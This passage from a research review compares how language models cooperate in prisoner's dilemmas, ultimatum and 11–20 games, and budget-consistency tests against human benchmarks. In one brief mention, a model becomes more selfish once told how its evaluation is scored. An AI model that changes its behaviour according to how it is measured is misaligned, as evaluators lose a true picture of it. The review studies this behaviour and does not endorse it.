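| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
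| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

The models differed much less in other kinds of game. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, scores ran from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess. Affonso concludes that models share a general competence at games because they are trained on similar text, while each developer's post-training shapes how much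 they cooperate. The results fit this account, but the study did not test it by varying the models' training.

### How solid the trends are

Affonso describes a fall in cooperation at OpenAI from 50.3% to 1.5% and a rise at Google from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI figures compare a Mini model with a smaller Nano model, but cooperation also fell within each line. Among the full-size models, cooperation fell and then recovered. The recovery may be complete, since GPT-5.4's 95% confidence interval, 39.8% to 57.0%, overlaps with GPT-4.1's. Google's rise is clear in the Flash line, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

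GPT-5.4 looks less cooperative in another game. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used the centipede game in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. Two players take turns either passing, which makes a shared sum grow, or ending the game and taking 75% of the sum. In one version, the players split the sum equally if neither ends the game early. GPT-5.1 always passed in this version, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from the third turn on. The researchers had switched off reasoning, so these results show only the models' immediate answers.

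Three models appear in both Affonso's study and Li and Shirado's, but their order from most to least cooperative is reversed. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games. DeepSeek V3 cooperated 3% of the time in Li and Shirado's study and 31.0% in Affonso's, and DeepSeek R1 0% and 36.6%. Repetition can't explain Gemini's low rate in Affonso's games, because it cooperated only 12.8% of the time in the first round. The wording may matter more, since Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labeled the choices only with letters. The rise in cooperation across Google's models therefore starts from a model that cooperates almost every time under another prompt.

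The harmful effect of reasoning is also missing from Affonso's data. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek V3.

The models also faced different partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another, against copies of themselves and against scripted strategies, with five trials per combination. The nine frontier models played only against scripted strategies, with one trial each. The difference in partners matters because most models respond to what their partner does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%.

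Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its partner defected. With Opus's mix of partner moves, it would therefore have cooperated in about 0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% = 51% of rounds after the first, instead of 37%. The gap between the two models would shrink from 31 percentage points to 17. This correction is probably somewhat too large, since a model's own cooperation also encourages some partners to cooperate. The same correction would leave GPT-5 Nano below 2%, so the difference between the two ends of the range would remain.

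Averaging over ten games causes a further problem. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points and the partner gets none, while mutual cooperation yields 6 points in total. Someone maximizing the joint payoff would therefore defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Llama 3.3 70B showed a weak version of this pattern across the ten games, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection. Affonso knows of no strategy that matches it, but in the harshest game the pattern would raise the joint payoff.

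A model's behavior can also change sharply from game to game. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five identical models played six ten-round games in which they announced their moves in advance. GPT-5.2 departed from its announced move 96.7% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3% of the time in a game where the reward depended on the group's lowest effort.

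Affonso compares the models' cooperation rates with a human average of about 37% from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but people often cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses human data in which the cooperation rate was 56.1% with a fixed partner. Compared with that figure, Claude Opus 4.6 is still cooperative but much less unusual.

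### Three kinds of final round

A purely self-interested player always defects in the last round, but Affonso reports that people still cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. The models followed three main patterns.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
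| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated as much in the last round as in the one before. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 switched to defecting in that round, and GPT-5 Nano defected throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell in between.

Averages hide most of this, since Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection lowers its ten-round average by only about 5 percentage points. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case in 20-round games against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 54.4%, but in the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Because only half the partners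 were generous, this last-round difference changes the overall average by only 2.5 percentage points.

Measuring bits of optimization doesn't help much either. If 80% to 90% of people defect in the last round, defecting in that round scores at most 0.3 bits for own payoff, even if the player planned it carefully. Cooperating scores 2.3 to 3.3 bits for joint payoff.

### What the patterns say about optimization

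To compare how much each pattern earns, suppose a player meets three partners for ten rounds each, with the payoffs from Affonso's main prisoner's dilemma. One partner always cooperates, one always defects and one plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the player's last move.

| Player's strategy | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection | Against tit-for-tat | Cooperation rate |
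|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 70% |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 | 32 | 9 | 32 | 63% |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 0% |
| Best possible | 50 | 10 | 32 | |

Defecting only in the last round is the best reply to tit-for-tat and looks like payoff maximization, but it takes only one step of foresight, and a model could have learned from its training text that players defect at the end. It is also far from the best reply to a partner who always cooperates. Affonso notes that the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until round nine and about defection in round ten. That fits a plan to build trust and then exploit it, although a model following a last-round rule would probably also mention defection.

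Gemini does not always show this pattern. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners who had a good reputation. When a partner had a bad reputation, its choice varied with the partner's facial expressions in the pictures. The partner's generosity, reputation and expressions do not affect the last-round payoffs, so a player maximizing its own points would have ignored them.

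In the example, constant defection earns 74 points in total, one more than tit-for-tat with a final defection, but it misses 18 of a possible 32 points against tit-for-tat partners. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated, so it hardly adjusted to partners who would have rewarded cooperation. The simple rule "always defect" fits this behavior at least as well as a search for the highest payoff.

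The Claude models' final-round cooperation rates of 57% to 59% are harder to interpret, but they probably reflect how many of the scripted partners were still cooperating rather than random choice. De Melo and colleagues report that the models generally defected in the last round against partners who had exploited them. A model maximizing the joint payoff would have cooperated even then, because cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 points to 5 in Affonso's game. The remaining explanations are that the model values returning cooperation for its own sake, or that it copies its partner without considering which round it is.

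Affonso can't rule out that these models fail to reason backward from the last round. Smaller models may well fail this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models that researchers can run on their own computers, and none of them defected more in a known last round. But the largest, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when the number of rounds was open-ended, which the paper attributes to a learned association with that type of game.

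Inability is a less convincing explanation for the larger Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated much less in round ten than in round nine, so it apparently took the end of the game into account, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, is unlikely to have lost that ability. De Melo and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.6 play a game in which cooperating always earns more, and it cooperated every time. GPT-4o and two other older models had cooperated only about 60% of the time in the same game. Sonnet 4.6's result shows that it can read the payoffs, but the game does not test backward reasoning because it offers no temptation to defect.

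A more direct test is to tell a model to maximize its own points and see whether it still cooperates at the end. Gao and Raffo gave this instruction to five small open models. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, cooperated in all 100 rounds, even when its partner changed between rounds and could not reciprocate. A successful maximizer would have defected, so Qwen either followed a fixed rule or failed to find the better option. The prompt also told the model that it was a human with limited ability to compute the best strategy, which may have discouraged it from calculating.

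Backward induction is a fair standard only if players know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The first version counted this as a departure from the equilibrium, but the correction notes that the prompts never revealed the number of rounds. Cooperating to the end can be rational when players don't know which round is the last.

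Planning no longer matters in the last round, so Abels and colleagues used it to check preferences they had fitted to questionnaires and allocation tasks. In every game, all the language models they tested earned more for themselves than those preferences predicted.

### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models with detailed results on cooperation are GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tests them in a simulated economy where models do tasks for credits and shut down if they cannot pay for their upkeep. It varies whether future partners will learn of a model's choice. A model that cooperates only for its reputation should cooperate less when future partners won't find out.

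Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public changed little. This suggests that it did not cooperate for the sake of its reputation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 shared more when their choices were public. When the prompt said that the researchers would repeat the evaluation many times and score the model by its average credits, Sol became much more selfish. Perrault and Wilder warn that these tendencies depend heavily on the framing and may not carry over to other settings. The environment has no data on human choices, so the results don't show where the models fall within the human range.

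Other recent studies come closer to such a placement but leave gaps. Saxena and colleagues tested recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models in five games, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. *BehaviorBench* (2026) has Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predict people's choices rather than make their own. Nobody appears to have published cooperation rates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 in a game with matching human data.

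## What models do when the payoffs change

A model that seems to be optimizing may only be giving the usual answer to a well-known game. Changing the payoffs can show which it is doing. If a different option becomes best, an optimizer switches to it, while a model repeating a familiar answer keeps its original choice. An optimizer should normally ignore changes that leave the best option the same, such as rewording the game or listing the options in the opposite order.

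### SILICA and its human benchmarks

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used both kinds of change. The study put twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, through a test suite called SILICA, with 9,115 runs in all. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and each could run on one consumer graphics card. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, public goods, ultimatum, dictator and trust games, along with two games described below. Each game had a published human result as a benchmark.

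Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to decide whether a model matched people. An ordinary significance test can easily fail to detect a difference when there are few runs, so "no significant difference" is poor evidence of a match. In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that counts as negligible. The model matches only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. Before the first run, Bin Tareaf published margins of 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 7 for the trust game and 10 for public goods contributions.

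Llama 3.1 8B contributed 55% of its points on average in the first round of the public goods game, with a standard deviation of 10 points over 30 runs. The human benchmark is 50%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 points. The difference would be significant in an ordinary test, but it is within the 10-point margin, so it counts as a match.

| Human result | Benchmark | Models that matched |
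|---|---|---|
| Public goods: first-round contribution | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods: last-round contribution | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum: offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator: gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | 20% to 50% | 0 of 12 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, where the human benchmark is a range, ten models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. The first-round matches with people in the public goods game are weaker evidence of human-like behavior than they seem, because a model that tends to choose equal splits would also contribute half. Qwen3 14B contributed exactly half in both the first and last rounds. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven models contributed more and only one contributed less. A simple program that bases its contributions on what the others give went from contributing 48% to 7% in the same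 game, so even a simple rule can reproduce the human decline.

### An ultimatum game in which refusing pays

In SILICA's altered ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it.

At first, the models responded to offers from copies of themselves, and seven of the nine never received an offer between 30 and 40 points. Offers in that range help show whether a model is copying people, who conventionally refuse offers below about a third of the total. A model copying them would accept 35 points even when refusing earns 40. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same schedule of offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each. The table shows what happened to each model's threshold, the offer at which it switched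 from refusing to accepting.

| Change when refusing paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rose | Qwen3 14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5 7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5 14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| New threshold at 30 | Qwen3 32B |
| No change | Three other models |
| No clear threshold | Qwen3 8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

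R1-Distill, the only model in the study with reasoning training, refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5 7B as having moved only part of the way, although a threshold of 40 looks correct. Qwen2.5 14B was the only model whose own offers matched the human average, but this did not predict how it would respond to incentives. It became *less* willing to refuse when the payoffs started to favor refusing.

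The thresholds are more informative than overall refusal rates. In the altered game, refusing earns more than accepting for six of the nine offers and the same for a seventh, so a model that always refuses can appear to follow the payoffs. Qwen1.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B refused nearly every offer even in the usual game, where accepting always earns more.

The changed payoffs clearly test only whether a model maximizes its own payoff. Accepting any offer gives the two players 100 points in total, while refusing in the changed version gives them 40, assuming the proposer still gets nothing. A player maximizing joint payoff would therefore accept every offer in both versions. Qwen3 8B did this, even accepting 10 points when it could have had 40. It also always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and contributed everything to the public good, which fits the same objective. But when the prompt asked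 it to reason step by step, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points, although the payoffs were the same. Joint-payoff maximization therefore does not explain its behavior well overall.

Qwen3 32B is harder to classify. It had no threshold in the usual game, and in the altered one it refused 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorized boundary, because 30 is close to the offers that people start to refuse. Mild generosity would produce the same pattern. If a responder weights its own payoff by 0.9 and the proposer's by 0.1, refusing is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. An offer of 30 is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34, and an offer of 33 is worth 36.4, so the responder refuses 30 and accepts 33. In the usual game it would accept every offer. Qwen3 32B also gave up only 7 and 3 points by accepting 33 and 37, so it came close to maximizing its own payoff.

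### Signs of memorized experiments

Another of SILICA's altered games gives clearer evidence of memory. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more in every round, whatever the partner does. Qwen3 32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is familiar from the ordinary game, and here it only loses points. Three of ten models defected in the last round like this. The same habit could explain Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection in Affonso's games, although results from much smaller models are weak evidence for that.

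SILICA also includes a recognition probe, in which the researcher shows a model the instructions outside the game and asks it to name the experiment. Models' ability to do so did not predict any of their behavior in the games. This doesn't rule out memorization, because a model may have learned an experiment's usual result without being able to name the experiment, and another may recognize the experiment but still work out the best choice. With only twelve models, the probe could also detect only a strong relationship.

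### Changes that should make no difference

When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma without changing the payoffs or the wording, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 40 percentage points. But changes in presentation had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step.

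List order can also mislead researchers about what a model is doing. In SILICA's naming game, 24 agents meet in pairs and try to agree on one of ten names. Several models agreed from the first meetings, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they were recalling a known result, but all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own random order, the five models that had agreed fastest still settled on a common name, but they took 75 to 129 meetings instead of at most 50.

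Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number can change how often models cooperate, even though it should matter no more than a change of currency. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers told the models to minimize their own penalties, and multiplied those penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation rates shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the prompt called them selfish than after it called them cooperative. Neither minimizing penalties alone nor taking the personas at face value would explain this.

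### The 11–20 game

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives what they asked for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game in *The 11-20 Money Request Game* to show how many steps ahead people think. A player who ignores the other asks for 20. One who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19 to earn 39, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Almost everyone in their experiments took at most three steps, and the most common request was 17, three steps down from 20.

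No single request can be an equilibrium, because the other player would do better by asking for one less, or for 20 if the request were 11. In equilibrium, players choose at random, with probabilities that make several requests pay the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 also pays 20 on average if the other player asks for 20 with probability 5%, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. The same calculation gives probabilities of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Asking for less than 15 pays less than 20 on average. Even perfect optimizers can therefore give varied answers, and a model that always gives the same answer is not playing the equilibrium.

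In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, play the game in 1,000 sessions each. The January 2025 version of the paper compares them with 108 people from the original experiment. Every model's distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one. GPT-3.5's answers were widely spread, while the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20.

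Gao and colleagues chose this game partly because models were less likely to have memorized it. They asked each model 100 times to reproduce the game's instructions, and the best model succeeded only 2.9% of the time. For the beauty contest, a classic game that also tests how many steps ahead players think, the models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time. Human-like play in the better-known game may therefore come partly from memory.

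The researchers then tried to make the models more human:

- Encouraging prompts and requests for step-by-step reasoning had very little effect on the largest models.
- Personas based on the demographic details of 143 real people did not make the answers more varied.
- When the prompt included three worked examples, the models mostly copied the numbers in them.
- Access to the original research paper brought GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 closer to people, but a significant difference remained.
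- After further training on the published choices and reasons, GPT-4o's distribution no longer differed significantly from the human one.

GPT-4o's success is limited because its training data contained the answers it had to reproduce. The result is also only a failure to find a difference, which is weaker evidence of similarity than passing an equivalence test.

Two variants changed the payoffs. In the first, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People responded by choosing 19 more often, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that the equilibrium does not change either, so giving the same answers was not necessarily a mistake. In the second variant, every request below 20 carries the same fixed cost. GPT-4 had explained its choice of 19 as a way to avoid losses. A player with that motive could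 now ask for less at no extra cost, but GPT-4's answers stayed the same. Some models had misread the rules. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel *more*.

In SILICA, larger Qwen3 models came closer to the human distribution in this reasoning game. The Wasserstein distance fell from about 5.7 shekels for Qwen3 4B to 0.6 for Qwen3 32B, the closest match to a human distribution in the study. But Qwen3 32B cooperated in 95% of its prisoner's dilemma rounds, far above the human range.

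### Evidence from larger and newer models

Bin Tareaf warns that SILICA does not establish how frontier models behave. Besides using smaller models, the study switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, and its one reasoning-trained model, R1-Distill, completed only part of the tests. In the rewording tests by Dong and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was more consistent than the others. The weak response to payoffs in SILICA may therefore be due as much to a lack of reasoning as to small size.

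*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives more direct evidence from three open models and three commercial ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One player chooses Top or Bottom while the other chooses Left or Right. With a base prize of $10, the first player earns $10 × *k* for Top and Left, $20 for Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. Against an opponent who picks each side half the time, Top earns 5*k* + 5 dollars on average and Bottom earns $15. Both earn $15 at *k* = 2, but Top earns $45 at *k* = 8.

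With reasoning on, all six models responded to the payoffs. At *k* = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers, close to the 96% of people who chose it in an earlier experiment. At *k* = 2, where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, the commercial models chose whichever was listed first at least 96% of the time. Using list order mainly to break ties in this way is compatible with optimization. Without reasoning, list order could override the payoffs. At *k* = 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma 4 31B always chose the first action listed, even though Top would have earned more against an evenly split opponent.

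These models responded to their own payoffs but did not play the equilibrium. As *k* rises, an opponent who expects Top to become more attractive should choose Left less often, just enough to make Top and Bottom equally good again. The first player should then keep choosing each half the time.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, also found choices that followed incentives. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, all eight of the more recent models they tested defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar their partner was to them. Six of the nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. If the partner will copy a switch to cooperation with probability *s*, switching pays when

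*sR* + (1 − *s*)*S* > *P*,

where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *S* the payoff from cooperating alone and *P* the payoff from mutual defection. In a smaller set of models, Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation mostly responded to changes in the payoffs as this kind of reasoning predicts. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception and defected whatever the similarity.

Post-training may make models more responsive to payoffs. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open base models with their post-trained versions in long repeated games. When each player's return from a contributed unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the public goods game, cooperation fell by 2.9 percentage points in the base models and by 10.5 points in the post-trained versions.

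In other games, commercial models hardly react to the payoffs. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six copies of a model 40 units each. Over ten rounds, the copies could pay into a shared pool with a target of 120 units. If the group missed the target, all players lost their remaining units with a stated probability *p*. If every player pays an equal share, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when *p* is above one half. In an earlier experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

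Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying could not help anyone. The table shows the average total paid per player. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and stated that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
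|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone did not stop most models from paying at zero risk, but stating the goal stopped Claude and Gemini. They could evidently recognize a pointless payment once the prompt gave them an objective, so their earlier payments are weak evidence about their ability to optimize. Both still paid a full share at a risk of 10%, as a very risk-averse player might. Strong risk aversion could also explain why Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid nearly the same at low and high risk under the original prompt, even though they mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked separately which plan earned more on average. It can't explain why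 Claude and Gemini paid under that prompt when there was no risk.

Foster used the developers' cheaper commercial models, as did Huynh and colleagues, so their results don't show how the most capable models respond when payoffs change.

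## Whether choices under changing budgets fit a single objective

In most tests with changed payoffs, the researcher has to name an objective first, and a model that fails may have a different one. Economists can avoid this problem by observing many choices at different prices and checking whether *any* objective could explain them all.

### Contradictory choices

Suppose a dictator divides 60 tokens twice. The first time, each token kept is worth 2 points to the dictator and each token passed is worth 1 point to the other player. The second time, each token kept is worth 1 point and each token passed is worth 2.

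| Budget | Tokens kept | Tokens passed | Own points | Other player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept tokens worth 2, passed tokens worth 1 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Kept tokens worth 1, passed tokens worth 2 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

On the first budget, the dictator chose 20 points for itself and 50 for the other player. Keeping 25 tokens and passing 20 would have given the dictator 50 points and the other player 20, with 15 tokens left to give both players more. The choice therefore reveals a preference for 20 and 50 over 50 and 20. But on the second budget, the dictator chose 50 and 20, although 20 and 50 would also have used only 45 tokens. No objective that ranks more points above fewer can explain both choices.

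The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this idea to chains of choices. If someone chooses A when B is affordable, and B when C is affordable, their choices reveal that A is at least as good to them as C. Choosing C when A would cost less than the full budget then violates the axiom.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why economists rely on this axiom. According to a theorem by Sydney Afriat, a set of choices from such budgets satisfies the axiom if and only if maximizing some continuous, increasing and concave objective would lead to all of them. A chooser who passes therefore cannot fail any other test of maximization on the same data, although many different objectives may fit equally well. With only one budget, as in the ordinary dictator game, every gift passes because there is no other choice for it to contradict.

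Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction to which one can shrink every budget so that no contradictions remain. In the example, each rejected outcome cost 45 of the 60 tokens, so the index is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the usual monetary interpretation, given in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a chooser with this index wastes up to a quarter of each budget through inconsistency. The index is 1 when some well-behaved objective explains every choice, but it can also be 1 when a contradiction is so slight that a tiny change in one choice would remove it.

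### Generous people are mostly consistent

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used budgets like these to test whether generosity is compatible with maximizing a single objective. They had 176 economics students divide 40 to 100 tokens at eight or eleven combinations of prices and amounts. One randomly chosen decision counted for real money, at 10 cents a point.

Only 18 students contradicted themselves at all. Of these, 14 still had an index of 1, and three scored below 0.95, the threshold Andreoni and Miller used for serious inconsistency. Simulated players who chose at random usually failed the test, 78% of them with eight budgets and 95% with eleven.

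Many of the students fitted a simple objective exactly. Forty kept everything at every price, which maximizes their own payoff; 25 always gave both players the same payoff, which maximizes equality; and 11 gave the tokens to whoever got more points from them, which maximizes joint payoff. The last two groups gave money away, so giving is not evidence against maximization. The other 57% of students followed one of the three patterns less exactly.

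These objectives also had some predictive value in another game. Andreoni and Miller used them to calculate that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In one of their earlier experiments, the cooperation rate was 20%.

The sharing budgets could not reveal spite, because every token went to one of the players. In an extra task, 34 of the students had the option of reducing both players' payoffs, and eight did so, mostly when the other player was due to get more. Responders in the ultimatum game also lower both payoffs when they refuse a low offer. An objective that explains someone's sharing may therefore not explain how they punish.

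### GPT-3.5 and later models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to another player, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of 25 choices 100 times. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and divided them among the standard version and two variations.

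In the standard version, GPT-3.5's average index ranged from 0.997 to 0.999 across the four tasks, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. Of the simulated random choosers, 99.9% violated the axiom, so the test was demanding enough to detect careless choices.

GPT-3.5's advantage disappeared when the presentation changed. The standard prompt gave the number of units one point would buy. One variation instead gave the number of points one unit would cost, without changing the budgets. In the other, the model picked from a list of 11 divisions. People also became less consistent in some tasks, but the model's scores fell further.

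Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. They tried a list of 21 options and a version with all 25 decisions in a single prompt.

| Chooser and format | Index, risk | Index, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| People, standard | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| GPT-3.5, standard | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.698 |
| GPT-3.5, list of options | 0.843 | 0.871 |
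| GPT-4o, standard | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek V3, standard | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single prompt | 0.841 | 0.756 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, standard | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, single prompt | 0.739 | 0.889 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.994 or above on the consistency index in every format, while both small models became less consistent with either the list or the single prompt. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the change in price wording, so it is unclear whether newer models still have the weakness that hurt GPT-3.5 most in the sharing task. Personas often changed the same models' choices in the economic games but had no significant effect on any model's index, which would not detect a switch from one consistent objective to another.

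Nobody appears to have published a budget test of the newest frontier models, and the evidence for the models of 2026 comes from other tests of consistency. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models violated the standard axioms of choice less often with reasoning switched on.

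### A perfect score without looking at prices

A player can score 1 while ignoring the prices. For example, the rule "keep half the tokens and pass half" leads to 60 and 30 points on the first budget in the example, and 30 and 60 on the second. These choices don't contradict each other, because each outcome would have required 75 tokens on the other budget, more than the player had. The rule never produces a contradiction, because it maximizes the product of the two payoffs at any prices. The rules "keep everything" and "give both players the same payoff" also always pass. A chatbot that always splits everything equally would therefore score 1.

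Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 responded to prices by correlating the relative amounts it chose with the relative prices. The correlation in the sharing task was −0.951, compared with −0.681 for people, where −1 is the strongest possible response. But this check does not rule out the half-and-half rule, which would score −1 because spending 50 points on each option buys more of whichever is cheaper.

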